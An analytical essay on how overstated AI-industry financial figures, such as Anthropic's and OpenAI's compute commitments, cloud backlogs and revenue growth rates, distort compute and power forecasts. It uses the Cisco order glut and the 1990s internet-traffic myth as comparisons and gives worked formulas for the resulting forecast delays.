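Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on November 2. The total excludes the AMD deal and the later Google chips because neither has a fixed dollar amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO* (2026). Without them, the newspaper's tally falls from $807 billion to $637 billion, so Anthropic's total is about 40% larger on the same basis. Data-center leases probably account for most of the difference. Anthropic's payments run to 2045, while the last contract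 in the press tallies ends in 2036. The company had also begun leasing sites through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, power and building operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

Some reports also give the wrong date or period for a total. The UA.News article dates $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025, months before the large Google and Amazon contracts began. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) describes the $518 billion as spending planned for "the coming year", although Reuters' own account gives the period as a decade. A forecaster who used the one-year period would overstate Anthropic's compute budget about sevenfold.

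### What Anthropic has to pay, and when

The table sorts the commitments by how firmly they bind Anthropic. Where Hindustan Times reports an amount from the November 2 filing, the table uses that amount. Otherwise, it uses the contract terms that Tom's Hardware collected.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | $437 billion | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
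| Payable if the supplier delivers | up to $86 billion | Nscale, Lambda |
| Cancellable from early 2027 | up to $120.5 billion | SpaceX |
| In Anthropic's total but not in the press lists | about $252 billion | probably data-center leases |
| No fixed amount, outside the total | $145–170 billion | AMD, further Google chips |

The first group is very firm. Anthropic must pay the shortfall if it spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a blog's tally of compute contracts, gives a similar total for non-cancelable commitments, $441.7 billion. It adds that Anthropic could leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier seriously breached them.

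The second group depends on companies that have not yet built much of what they have sold. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the commitments Nscale holds at 3,133 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale delivers and Anthropic accepts. If Nscale delivers late, Anthropic pays less and gets less compute, so a forecaster should adjust spending and compute together.

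The SpaceX lease is the clearest example of a soft commitment. It would run into 2029 and costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would stop paying at the end of June. Even if it paid the full rate for the nine months from October 2026, it would spend $28 billion, so at least three-quarters of the $120.5 billion is optional.

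A compute forecast that counts only the binding $28 billion would be too cautious. The lease began at $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and has since more than doubled, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't regret it. A forecaster who sees an even chance of cancellation at the first opportunity could enter $74 billion, halfway between the binding amount and the maximum. SpaceX can also cancel, as The Indian Express (2026) notes, so Anthropic could lose the capacity even if it wants to keep it.

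Timing matters more than cancellation. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals alone would cost $103 billion a year, but it spread most of them evenly over their terms and counted SpaceX at the full monthly rate. The site acknowledges that payments will rise gradually as capacity arrives, so Anthropic's own schedule is the better guide to the coming year.

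Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter, or $9.8 billion, which is $39 billion annualized. The scheduled payments imply that its compute spending will rise by about 80% within a year. This comparison is rough because Anthropic may pay before it books the cost and may buy more capacity at short notice. It is still far more useful than comparing $900.9 billion with current spending.

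Anthropic can pay the first year's bill. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and bank credit available, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. It expected to raise another $84.6 billion from the listing and a private share sale at the middle of its price range. It then priced the shares above that range, TheWrap (2026) reports. Hindustan Times divides the whole $895 billion by Anthropic's cash and gets nearly seven, but this compares almost two decades of payments with a single day's balance.

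The later years depend on sales that Anthropic hasn't made yet. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes minimum payments to the same three cloud companies that resell Claude. Losing their business would cut Anthropic's revenue but not those payments. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes to cover lease payments, so it may also end up funding some of its own sales, which makes that part of its backlog weaker evidence of demand.

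### Following one dollar up the supply chain

Suppose a lab commits to pay a cloud company $1 for computing time, the cloud company orders 60 cents' worth of chips, and the chipmaker orders 20 cents' worth of memory. As with Larkfield's $5 billion contract, each purchase can appear as both the buyer's commitment and the seller's backlog.

| Contract | Buyer's commitment | Seller's backlog |
|---|---|---|
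| Lab buys computing time | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud company buys chips | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Chipmaker buys memory | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.80 | $1.80 |

Adding both columns gives $3.60, although the lab will pay only $1. The sellers' backlogs alone still add up to $1.80, because the price of the computing time already covers the chips, and the price of the chips covers the memory. A forecaster has to count only one contract in the chain. The lab's commitment best measures demand from labs. The chip order is a better guide to how much hardware is coming, since the rest of the lab's $1 pays for buildings, power and the cloud company's profit.

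In a recent Broadcom deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed up to about $43 billion in case Anthropic fails to pay. The same equipment can then appear as Broadcom's sale, the new company's purchase, the lenders' loans, Anthropic's lease and Broadcom's guarantee.

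Across the industry, the duplication runs to trillions of dollars. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to spend more than $3 trillion, including about $1.3 trillion on future leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases. Adding Anthropic's $0.9 trillion and the $1.7 trillion backlog of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would give $5.6 trillion. But much of the backlog is money that labs owe, and the cloud companies will spend part of the $3 trillion fulfilling it.

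The suppliers' filings don't give enough detail to remove the overlap exactly. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google and Amazon report their contracts with Anthropic, which are among Anthropic's largest, only as part of much bigger totals. It is easier to start with the labs' contracts and subtract them from the cloud companies' backlogs.

### How much of the cloud backlog the labs owe

Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion on September 30, 2026, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The release doesn't show how much of that OpenAI owes. AIStockWire counts OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Anthropic has committed another $44.9 billion. Together, the two commitments equal 44% of the backlog. OpenAI has used part of its commitment since October 2025, so the true share may be a little lower. But Microsoft told investors in January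 2026 that OpenAI alone made up about 45% of its then $625 billion backlog, so 44% for both labs isn't obviously too high.

Oracle has a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. Its total backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, which would make OpenAI's share about 57%. Oracle has had most of a year to sign other customers since then, so the share may have changed considerably.

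Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion before September-quarter results came out, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). Subtracting Microsoft's $677 billion leaves about $1 trillion for the other two. Amazon's contracts with the two labs total $248 billion, and Anthropic owes Google about $121 billion.

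| Supplier | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | $295 billion | 44% |
| Oracle | $523 billion (November 2025) | $300 billion | 57% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | about $1 trillion (mid-2026) | $369 billion | about 37% |

Any of these shares could easily be off by five or ten percentage points, because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, using the maximum for capped contracts, and some contracts may be newer than the backlog in the same row. Even so, two labs owe roughly two-fifths of the largest cloud companies' backlog, and neither can pay its share from current revenue. A forecaster who treats the four backlogs as independent evidence of demand is largely counting the same two customers' plans four times.

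### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI's commitments are harder to restate because most of its signed contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. AIStockWire puts those contracts at $730.4 billion, but a forecaster can't tell how much of that sum resembles Anthropic's contract with Amazon and how much resembles Anthropic's lease from SpaceX.

OpenAI's spending plans have also changed a lot. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the press reported a target of about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. Later reports gave $750 billion and then $856 billion, also through 2030. The averages below assume that the last three figures cover the five years from 2026 through 2030.

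| Reported total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| $750 billion | 2026–2030 | $150 billion |
| $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The total fell by 57%, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but the yearly average fell by only 31%. The $856 billion plan returns OpenAI's yearly average to roughly the pace it described in 2025. If that plan counts only spending from late 2026 onward, the average is about $200 billion a year, which is above the 2025 pace.

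The totals may also differ in what they cover. Altman's total included deals that were still letters of intent, while the $600 billion was a spending target, so OpenAI could move from one to the other without cancelling anything. The increase from $600 billion to $856 billion could reflect more computing power, higher prices for the same amount, or a wider definition that includes costs such as electricity and leases. Until OpenAI publishes a breakdown, a forecaster should use $120 billion to $200 billion a year and avoid fitting a trend to the successive totals.

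Microsoft's accounts give some indication of OpenAI's current spending. Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. That includes both payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch puts the share at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, so Microsoft's share for the quarter would be at most about $2.5 billion. Cloud services would then account for around $7.5 billion a quarter, or $30 billion a year.

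OpenAI also buys compute from other suppliers, but it would probably have to increase its spending several times over to average even $120 billion a year. At the end of September it owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, which isn't alarming for a large business customer. If the amount owed began to grow much faster than the revenue, it would be an early sign that OpenAI was struggling to pay.

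### What capital spending measures

Capital spending is firmer evidence than backlog because the company has already bought the assets, and no customer can cancel the purchase. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, about 30% more than a year earlier. But adding capital spending to backlog would count some of the same demand twice, because companies build data centers partly to deliver what they have already sold.

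Capital spending is also a poor measure of current demand. In July Microsoft told investors to expect more than $50 billion of spending in the quarter, but it spent at least 10% less than that. Azure's sales still grew 48%, more than the 45% or so that investors had hoped for. Someone who used capital spending to estimate demand would have wrongly concluded that demand was weaker than expected.

The delay between ordering and use explains much of this. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the compute it used in the third quarter of 2026 mostly reflected what it expected in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was less than $1 billion a quarter. It had ordered too little and had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. If demand slowed now, it would have ordered too much, and spending would stay high for a year or more after demand stopped justifying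 it.

Total capital spending includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vehicles. The total therefore overstates AI spending but can hide some of its growth. If a company's total rises from $100 billion to $160 billion in a year while its non-AI spending stays at $40 billion, the total has grown 60%, but AI spending has doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion. Total capital spending can also leave out rented capacity. According to Al Bayan, slightly under half of Meta's $800 billion of future commitments is for data-center leases that haven't started.

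Component prices can greatly affect how many chips a budget buys. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, so a 40% rise in memory prices would raise that cost by 25%. If chipmakers also raised their prices by 25%, a company that increased its chip budget by 30% would get only 4% more chips. If components were a quarter of the selling price and chipmakers passed on only the extra dollars, chip prices would rise about 6% and the increased budget would buy 22% more chips.

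A compute forecaster should therefore divide the part of capital spending that goes to AI hardware by the current price of a unit of computing power. Better chips lower that price, and shortages raise it. Dividing total spending by last year's price would count price increases from a memory shortage as growth in the compute stock.

### Cisco's duplicate orders

Cisco, then the leading maker of internet networking equipment, took orders as a sign of demand in 2000 and lost heavily. Equipment was scarce, so some customers facing long waits ordered the same equipment from Cisco and a competitor, or through two distributors, and planned to keep whichever arrived first. Cisco's orders grew faster than its customers' needs, and Cisco bought parts to fill those orders. Manufacturers competing for the same Cisco work added further duplication, because each tried to reserve the components for it.

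Then telecom companies could no longer raise money, and customers cancelled orders. Cisco's sales fell about 30% in one quarter, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory. Cisco had spent real money on the parts, so a forecaster counting its spending would have had no warning.

Anthropic has little reason to place duplicate orders under its firmest contracts, since it would have to pay for both. The SpaceX lease is more plausibly a duplicate. It reaches full capacity in December 2026 and becomes cancellable just as more of the chips leased through Broadcom begin to arrive, so Anthropic may have wanted it partly as a stopgap. But Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it hadn't yet ordered more than it could use.

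A wave of cancellations would also affect the compute stock differently from the way it affected Cisco's inventory. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else, probably for less, and they would remain in the world's compute stock. Chips not yet made might never be produced. A forecaster who expects cancellations should therefore reduce only the forecast of future deliveries and keep the estimate of installed capacity unchanged.

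## Calculating how far an overstatement moves a forecast

To work out how late a forecast will come true, a forecaster needs the size of the overstatement, the growth rate, and an estimate of whether the overstatement changed over time. An error in the level of revenue usually delays the forecast by a few months. An error in the growth rate causes a longer delay, which increases the further ahead the forecast extends.

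### A constant overstatement

Suppose a lab's true revenue is R today and multiplies by G every year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a threshold X. It gets there after t years, when R × G^t = X. The forecaster starts from a figure that is too high by a factor of m, and so predicts p years, from m × R × G^p = X. Both expressions equal X, so:

R × G^t = m × R × G^p

Dividing both sides by R × G^p leaves G^(t − p) = m. Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

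t − p = ln(m) ÷ ln(G)

This is the time the true revenue takes to grow by a factor of m. Neither R nor X appears in the result, so the delay is the same for every threshold. For a 25% overstatement at threefold growth, ln(1.25) is 0.223 and ln(3) is 1.099, so the delay is 0.223/1.099 = 0.203 years, or 2.4 months.

| Overstatement (m) | Revenue doubles each year | Triples | Grows fivefold | Grows tenfold |
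|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 months | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 3.9 months | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 12.0 months | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The calculation should use the growth rate expected between now and the threshold. If growth slows from threefold to twofold a year, the same 25% error moves the forecast by 3.9 months instead of 2.4.

The table uses m, the factor by which a figure was too high, so a percentage cut must first be converted to that factor. A figure that needs a 25% cut was too high by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. Removing partner fees from Anthropic's revenue cuts it by 8% to 17%, so m is between 1.09 and 1.20, and the delay at threefold growth is one to two months. Counting Anthropic's marketplace sales the way OpenAI does would cut revenue by 38% and delay the forecast by about five months. The delay is longer still, between seven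 and eight months, if the forecast compared Anthropic's September run rate with a threshold meant for a full year's revenue, because the run rate was twice the past year's revenue.

Sometimes the error cancels out. Suppose a forecaster notices that a lab trained a certain size of model when its run rate was $10 billion, and expects a much larger model when the run rate reaches $100 billion. If both run rates are 25% too high, the predicted date doesn't change. The rule applies only when the threshold is in true dollars and the starting figure is overstated.

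### An overstatement that builds up

Suppose the figure was accurate two years ago and is 25% too high today. The forecaster sees reported revenue triple in each of those two years, a ninefold rise, and predicts when revenue will reach 100 times today's reported figure.

The predicted time is ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or 4.605 ÷ 1.099, which is 4.19 years.

Dividing the ninefold rise by 1.25 shows that true revenue rose 7.2-fold in two years. That is 2.68-fold a year, the square root of 7.2.

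True revenue also starts lower, at today's reported figure divided by 1.25, so it must grow 125-fold to reach the threshold. That takes ln(125) ÷ ln(2.68) = 4.828 ÷ 0.987 = 4.89 years.

The threshold therefore comes 0.70 years late, or about 8.4 months. The lower starting point accounts for 2.7 months of the delay, and slower growth for the other 5.7.

A general formula saves repeating these steps. Let T be the number of years used to measure growth, p the predicted time, and K the threshold divided by today's reported figure. The measured growth rate is G × m^(1/T), where G is the true rate, so its logarithm is ln(G) + ln(m) ÷ T. The forecaster's prediction satisfies:

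ln(K) = p × [ln(G) + ln(m) ÷ T]

True revenue must grow by a factor of m × K, so the actual time t satisfies:

t × ln(G) = ln(K) + ln(m)

Substituting for ln(K), dividing by ln(G) and subtracting p gives:

t − p = [ln(m) ÷ ln(G)] × (1 + p ÷ T)

The first bracket is the delay from a constant overstatement. It is multiplied by the second bracket, which is one plus the ratio of the forecast's length to the measuring period. In the example, 0.226 × (1 + 4.19 ÷ 2) again gives 0.70 years. The next table keeps the 25% overstatement and the measured threefold growth but varies the other two inputs.

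| Overstatement built up over | True annual growth | Delay to a tenfold rise | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.40 | 9 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Two years | 2.68 | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Four years | 2.84 | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |

Fitting a line through nine quarterly figures, instead of comparing the first and last, roughly halves the error in the growth rate if only the latest figure is wrong. If the overstatement built up steadily, both methods give the same wrong growth rate.

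Later headline figures may not reveal the mistake. If the overstatement keeps growing at the same rate, reported revenue will keep tripling every year, as predicted, while true revenue falls further behind. To find the error, the forecaster has to check the headline figures against accounts or some physical quantity.

The error can also make a forecast too late. If the figure was 25% too high two years ago and is accurate now, true growth was 3.35-fold a year, and the hundredfold rise comes four to five months earlier than forecast. This could happen when a company moves from generous private definitions of revenue to audited accounts.

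### The measuring window

Accurate figures can produce very different growth rates, depending on the dates chosen. Annualizing three months' growth means raising the growth factor to the fourth power. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.44-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, equivalent to 36-fold a year. In the following quarter it grew 1.47-fold, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year.

| Period | Growth | Annualized | Time to grow tenfold |
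|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter of 2026 (revenue) | 2.44× | 36× | 8 months |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 (revenue) | 1.47× | 4.6× | 18 months |
| End-July to end-October 2026 (run rate) | 1.25× | 2.4× | 31 months |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 (revenue) | 12.3× | 12.3× | 11 months |

The choice among these periods moves the date of a tenfold rise by almost two years. At the slowest of the four rates, a constant 25% overstatement would move it by three months. Correcting Anthropic's revenue for partner fees therefore matters less than avoiding extrapolation from a single quarter.

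Annualizing growth from a short period also magnifies small errors. The reported run rate of $65 billion for the end of July could easily be 3% too high or too low. Annualizing raises quarterly growth to the fourth power, so the annual rate could be anywhere from 2.1-fold to 2.7-fold. A 5% overstatement arising within one quarter would raise the annualized growth rate by 22%.

Growth varied more from month to month than the apparently steady slowdown in the first three rows of the table suggests. Growth from the end of July to the end of September annualizes to 1.7-fold, while growth in October alone annualizes to almost fivefold.

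The most recent growth rate isn't always the best guide to future growth. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's run rate had grown tenfold a year since passing $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025, and suggested that growth might already be slowing. The run rate then rose ninefold in the ten months from the end of 2025 to the end of October 2026, which is 14-fold a year. Both estimates were too low, and the one based on more recent data was further off.

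The labs' combined revenue is a better basis for forecasting the whole industry's compute than one lab's revenue, because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. You and Bye calculate that the two labs' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. These rates still vary widely, but much less than Anthropic's alone. They think coding agents may have caused a temporary burst early in 2026, as ChatGPT did in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

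I would run any revenue forecast twice, once with growth over the past year and once with growth over the latest quarter or two, and publish both dates. Because of the p ÷ T term, I would trust the shorter period less as the forecast gets longer. When three months of data are used to forecast two years ahead, the delay is nine times what a constant overstatement would produce.

Extrapolating a growth rate is also a useful check on it. At 36-fold annual growth, Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of $46 billion would become $1.6 trillion a year later and $58 trillion the year after that, about half of the world economy. Revenue can't keep growing that fast for two years, and it may already have slowed within two quarters.

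### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko ran this kind of check on a belief that had shaped the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Executives, analysts and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days. Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic about 17 million times. Divided among 500 million users, that would have been 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

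The claim had started with real data. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002) reports that it first formally appeared in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The paper quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist at UUNET. UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between cities. A 1998 report by the U.S. Department of Commerce then stated that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Odlyzko, in a message quoted by Coluccio (2010), traced the department's footnote to Inktomi and from there to O'Dell.

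Traffic really had grown about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online. Coffman and Odlyzko found that Inktomi had used no data from after 1996, so people were still quoting the growth rate years after it had ended. Extrapolating from Anthropic's second quarter is the same mistake.

People also misunderstood what UUNET was measuring. Odlyzko explained on a network engineers' mailing list in 2010 that O'Dell and UUNET's John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, which was gaining market share. The press and public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. UUNET's staff were partly to blame, since Dreazen quotes UUNET's chief operating officer telling the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

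Until the end of 1994, the US government's science agency funded the main internet backbone and published its traffic. The private carriers that took over mostly did not publish their figures, so Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had to estimate traffic from the networks that did. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year, and *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the estimates to the end of 2000. The table compares these estimates with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the midpoint of the 1997 estimate.

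| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |

Doubling every 100 days is 12.6-fold growth a year, or almost 2,000-fold over three years. Estimated growth over three years was about eightfold, so the forecast was more than 200 times too high. The claim implied that an eightfold rise would take 300 days, but it took three years. The estimates are rough, but if traffic had tripled each year, as the consulting firm RHK thought, the claim would still have been about 70 times too high after three years.

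Defenders of the claim argued that scarce capacity was limiting traffic and that users would fill any new lines. But when JANET, Britain's academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. On the US link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year for almost five years, with only a brief spurt when capacity tripled. Academic users aren't typical of everyone online, but these were among the heaviest users and had little reason to limit their use.

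### What capacity planners did with the claim

Network builders used the claim to justify laying far more fiber-optic cable than they needed. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber in the United States couldn't keep up. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks. By 2000, ten of the largest US networks had about 40 fibers in service and 570 unused, according to *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

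Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* estimates that the potential capacity of long-distance fiber grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew only about fourfold. Capacity grew this much because companies installed five times as many miles of fiber and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data.

Demand grew so much less than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997, the internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling each year. Private business lines and similar services used 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year. At those rates, internet traffic grows 16-fold in four years, private lines and similar services 3.8-fold, and voice calls 1.5-fold. Weighting each by its share of bandwidth gives a fourfold rise in total demand.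 A planner who knew the internet's true growth rate but applied it to the whole network would still have predicted four times the actual demand. Applying Anthropic's growth rate to all AI chips would repeat that mistake.

The traffic claim doesn't explain the whole glut. Fiber mileage grew fivefold, not much faster than demand, so the new cable would have been nearly the right amount if the equipment hadn't improved. Many companies also built along the same routes, each expecting to win customers from the others. The claim made it easier for all of them to raise money and ignore the competition.

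The claim also affected decisions inside established companies. In 2010 Odlyzko summarized what dozens of network engineers had told him about those years. As he recalled, one said that before 1995 the engineers at a large internet provider used to double the marketing department's forecasts, and that at the peak of the boom marketing wanted double the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Experienced engineers at large companies knew the claim was false, but few said so in public, partly because it was useful in arguments over budgets.

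AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Its own traffic was growing fourfold, so its managers believed they were rapidly losing market share. In late 2000, Odlyzko and Coffman's figures persuaded them that internet traffic was only doubling each year, which meant that their share had been doubling each year too. Odlyzko writes that many at the meeting seemed disappointed, because falling behind had been a good argument for more money.

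### When compute responds only partly to revenue

The formulas so far give delays in revenue. To turn them into delays in compute, a forecaster has to estimate b, the percentage by which compute rises when revenue rises 1%. If b is 1, a 25% overstatement of revenue makes the compute forecast 25% too high. If b is 0.5, the compute forecast is too high by a factor of the square root of 1.25, or about 12%.

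This damping doesn't always shorten the delay. If revenue triples each year, b is 0.5, and nothing else adds to compute, compute grows only 1.73-fold a year. At that slower rate, the smaller error takes just as long to make up, so the delay is still 2.4 months.

The delay shrinks if compute also grows for other reasons, such as cheaper chips or more money from investors. If H is the growth rate of compute from all causes, the delay is b × ln(m) ÷ ln(H). With b at 0.5 and compute tripling each year, a constant 25% overstatement of revenue delays compute by 1.2 months. If the overstatement built up over two years, a hundredfold rise in compute arrives about four months late, roughly half the delay for revenue.

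Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of b. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 4.3 times as high. Dividing ln(4.3) by ln(13) gives a b of about 0.57.

The response appears stronger in the third quarter. Compute costs were $9.8 billion, up from an average of about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, based on the half-year total in Khaleej Times. Both costs and revenue slightly more than doubled, which puts b at about 1.1. But about half of the third-quarter cost was for extra capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice. Without it, compute costs would have risen only 8%.

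Compute therefore seems to follow revenue after a delay, since capacity arrives a year or more after a lab orders it, unless the lab pays extra to get it sooner. These figures are also in dollars, and the short-notice capacity was expensive, so compute rose less than spending did. A range of 0.5 to 1 for b seems reasonable. The lower end suits forecasts for the next year, when most capacity is already under contract, and the upper end suits longer forecasts.

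### When funding stops

These calculations all assume that the overstatement misleads only the forecaster and doesn't change what the lab builds. If investors and lenders also believed the inflated figure, they might stop providing money when they learned it was wrong. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its compute suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without that financing contracted capacity might arrive late or not at all.

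No smooth formula applies in that case, because the length of the delay depends little on the size of the overstatement. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to triple in each of the next two years, but funding stops after one year and no new capacity arrives for 18 months. If growth then resumes at the old pace, compute reaches the forecast level 18 months late. If compute only doubles each year after the pause, the remaining threefold rise takes 19 months instead of 12, and the total delay is 25 months. These delays would be the same whether investors had reacted to a revenue figure that was 10% too high or 50% too high. Even a large overstatement might not cause a halt if a lab had enough cash to keep building.

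A halt should therefore be a separate scenario with its own probability and length. If a forecaster gives an 18-month halt a 10% chance, someone deciding whether to build a power plant needs to see both the 90% chance of no delay and the 10% chance of an 18-month delay. Averaging them gives a delay of 1.8 months, which looks like the effect of a small accounting error.

The telecom crash gives some idea of how long a halt could last. By 2002 the price of network capacity had fallen an average of 65% a year for two years, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. Dreazen reported that new fiber companies would find it almost impossible to raise money for the foreseeable future. The Los Angeles Times expected the glut on the most heavily built routes to last at least five more years, even though traffic was still doubling annually. A halt in AI construction might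 be shorter, because Anthropic was still short of compute in the third quarter of 2026, while the fiber companies had far more capacity than their customers could use.

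## Checking data-center and power forecasts against what is built

Forecasters also use financial figures to predict how many data centers companies will build and how much electricity the centers will use. These forecasts are easier to check than revenue forecasts because data centers show up in satellite images, electricity meter readings and chip sales. Checking matters most when a forecast is based on plans, which developers can drop at little cost.

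### Four starting points for a forecast

| Starting point | What it counts | How inflated demand gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | Chips or servers that manufacturers have delivered or expect to deliver | Buyers order too much, or pay with their suppliers' money |
| Spending plans | What companies tell investors they will spend | Companies plan for revenue that may not arrive |
| Announced sites | Projects that developers have made public | Developers announce sites before they have customers or funding |
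| Connection requests | Power that developers have asked a grid for | One project files in several places |

Past deliveries are the most reliable of these figures, because buyers will probably install the chips they have received, whoever paid for them. Expected deliveries depend partly on orders, and buyers who fear a shortage may order too much, as Cisco's customers did. But while factories are at full capacity, extra orders lengthen the waiting list without increasing deliveries.

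Spending plans based on a mistaken belief about revenue usually repeat the error for only a year or so. Grid connection requests can distort a forecast far more, because developers file them years ahead and commit very little money.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known forecast of data centers' electricity use, which it bases mainly on hardware data. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that expected near-term server shipments were a "key input" to the agency's 2025 forecast. For its latest forecast, published in November 2026, the IEA used yearly shipments of AI servers and satellite images of 93 large AI sites, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

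Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the IEA's new forecast has data centers using 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. The agency forecast 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later, so its figure for 2030 rose only 6% in 19 months. Connection requests in Texas grew almost eightfold over roughly the same period, so the IEA's method evidently doesn't raise the forecast in proportion to requests.

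One reason is that the agency lowers its forecast to account for shortages. It expects limited supplies of memory, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction for years. Developers have planned more capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids can support, and the agency says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

A stable forecast can still be wrong. Shipments give little information about demand four years ahead, so the IEA also has to assume how fast people will adopt AI and how efficient it will become. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by data centers grew 17% in 2025, as the agency had projected, but one year is a short test. In the same analysis, the IEA warns that construction is sensitive to market sentiment because it needs outside money. Inflated revenue figures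 could affect the forecast by helping to attract funding for construction that later stops.

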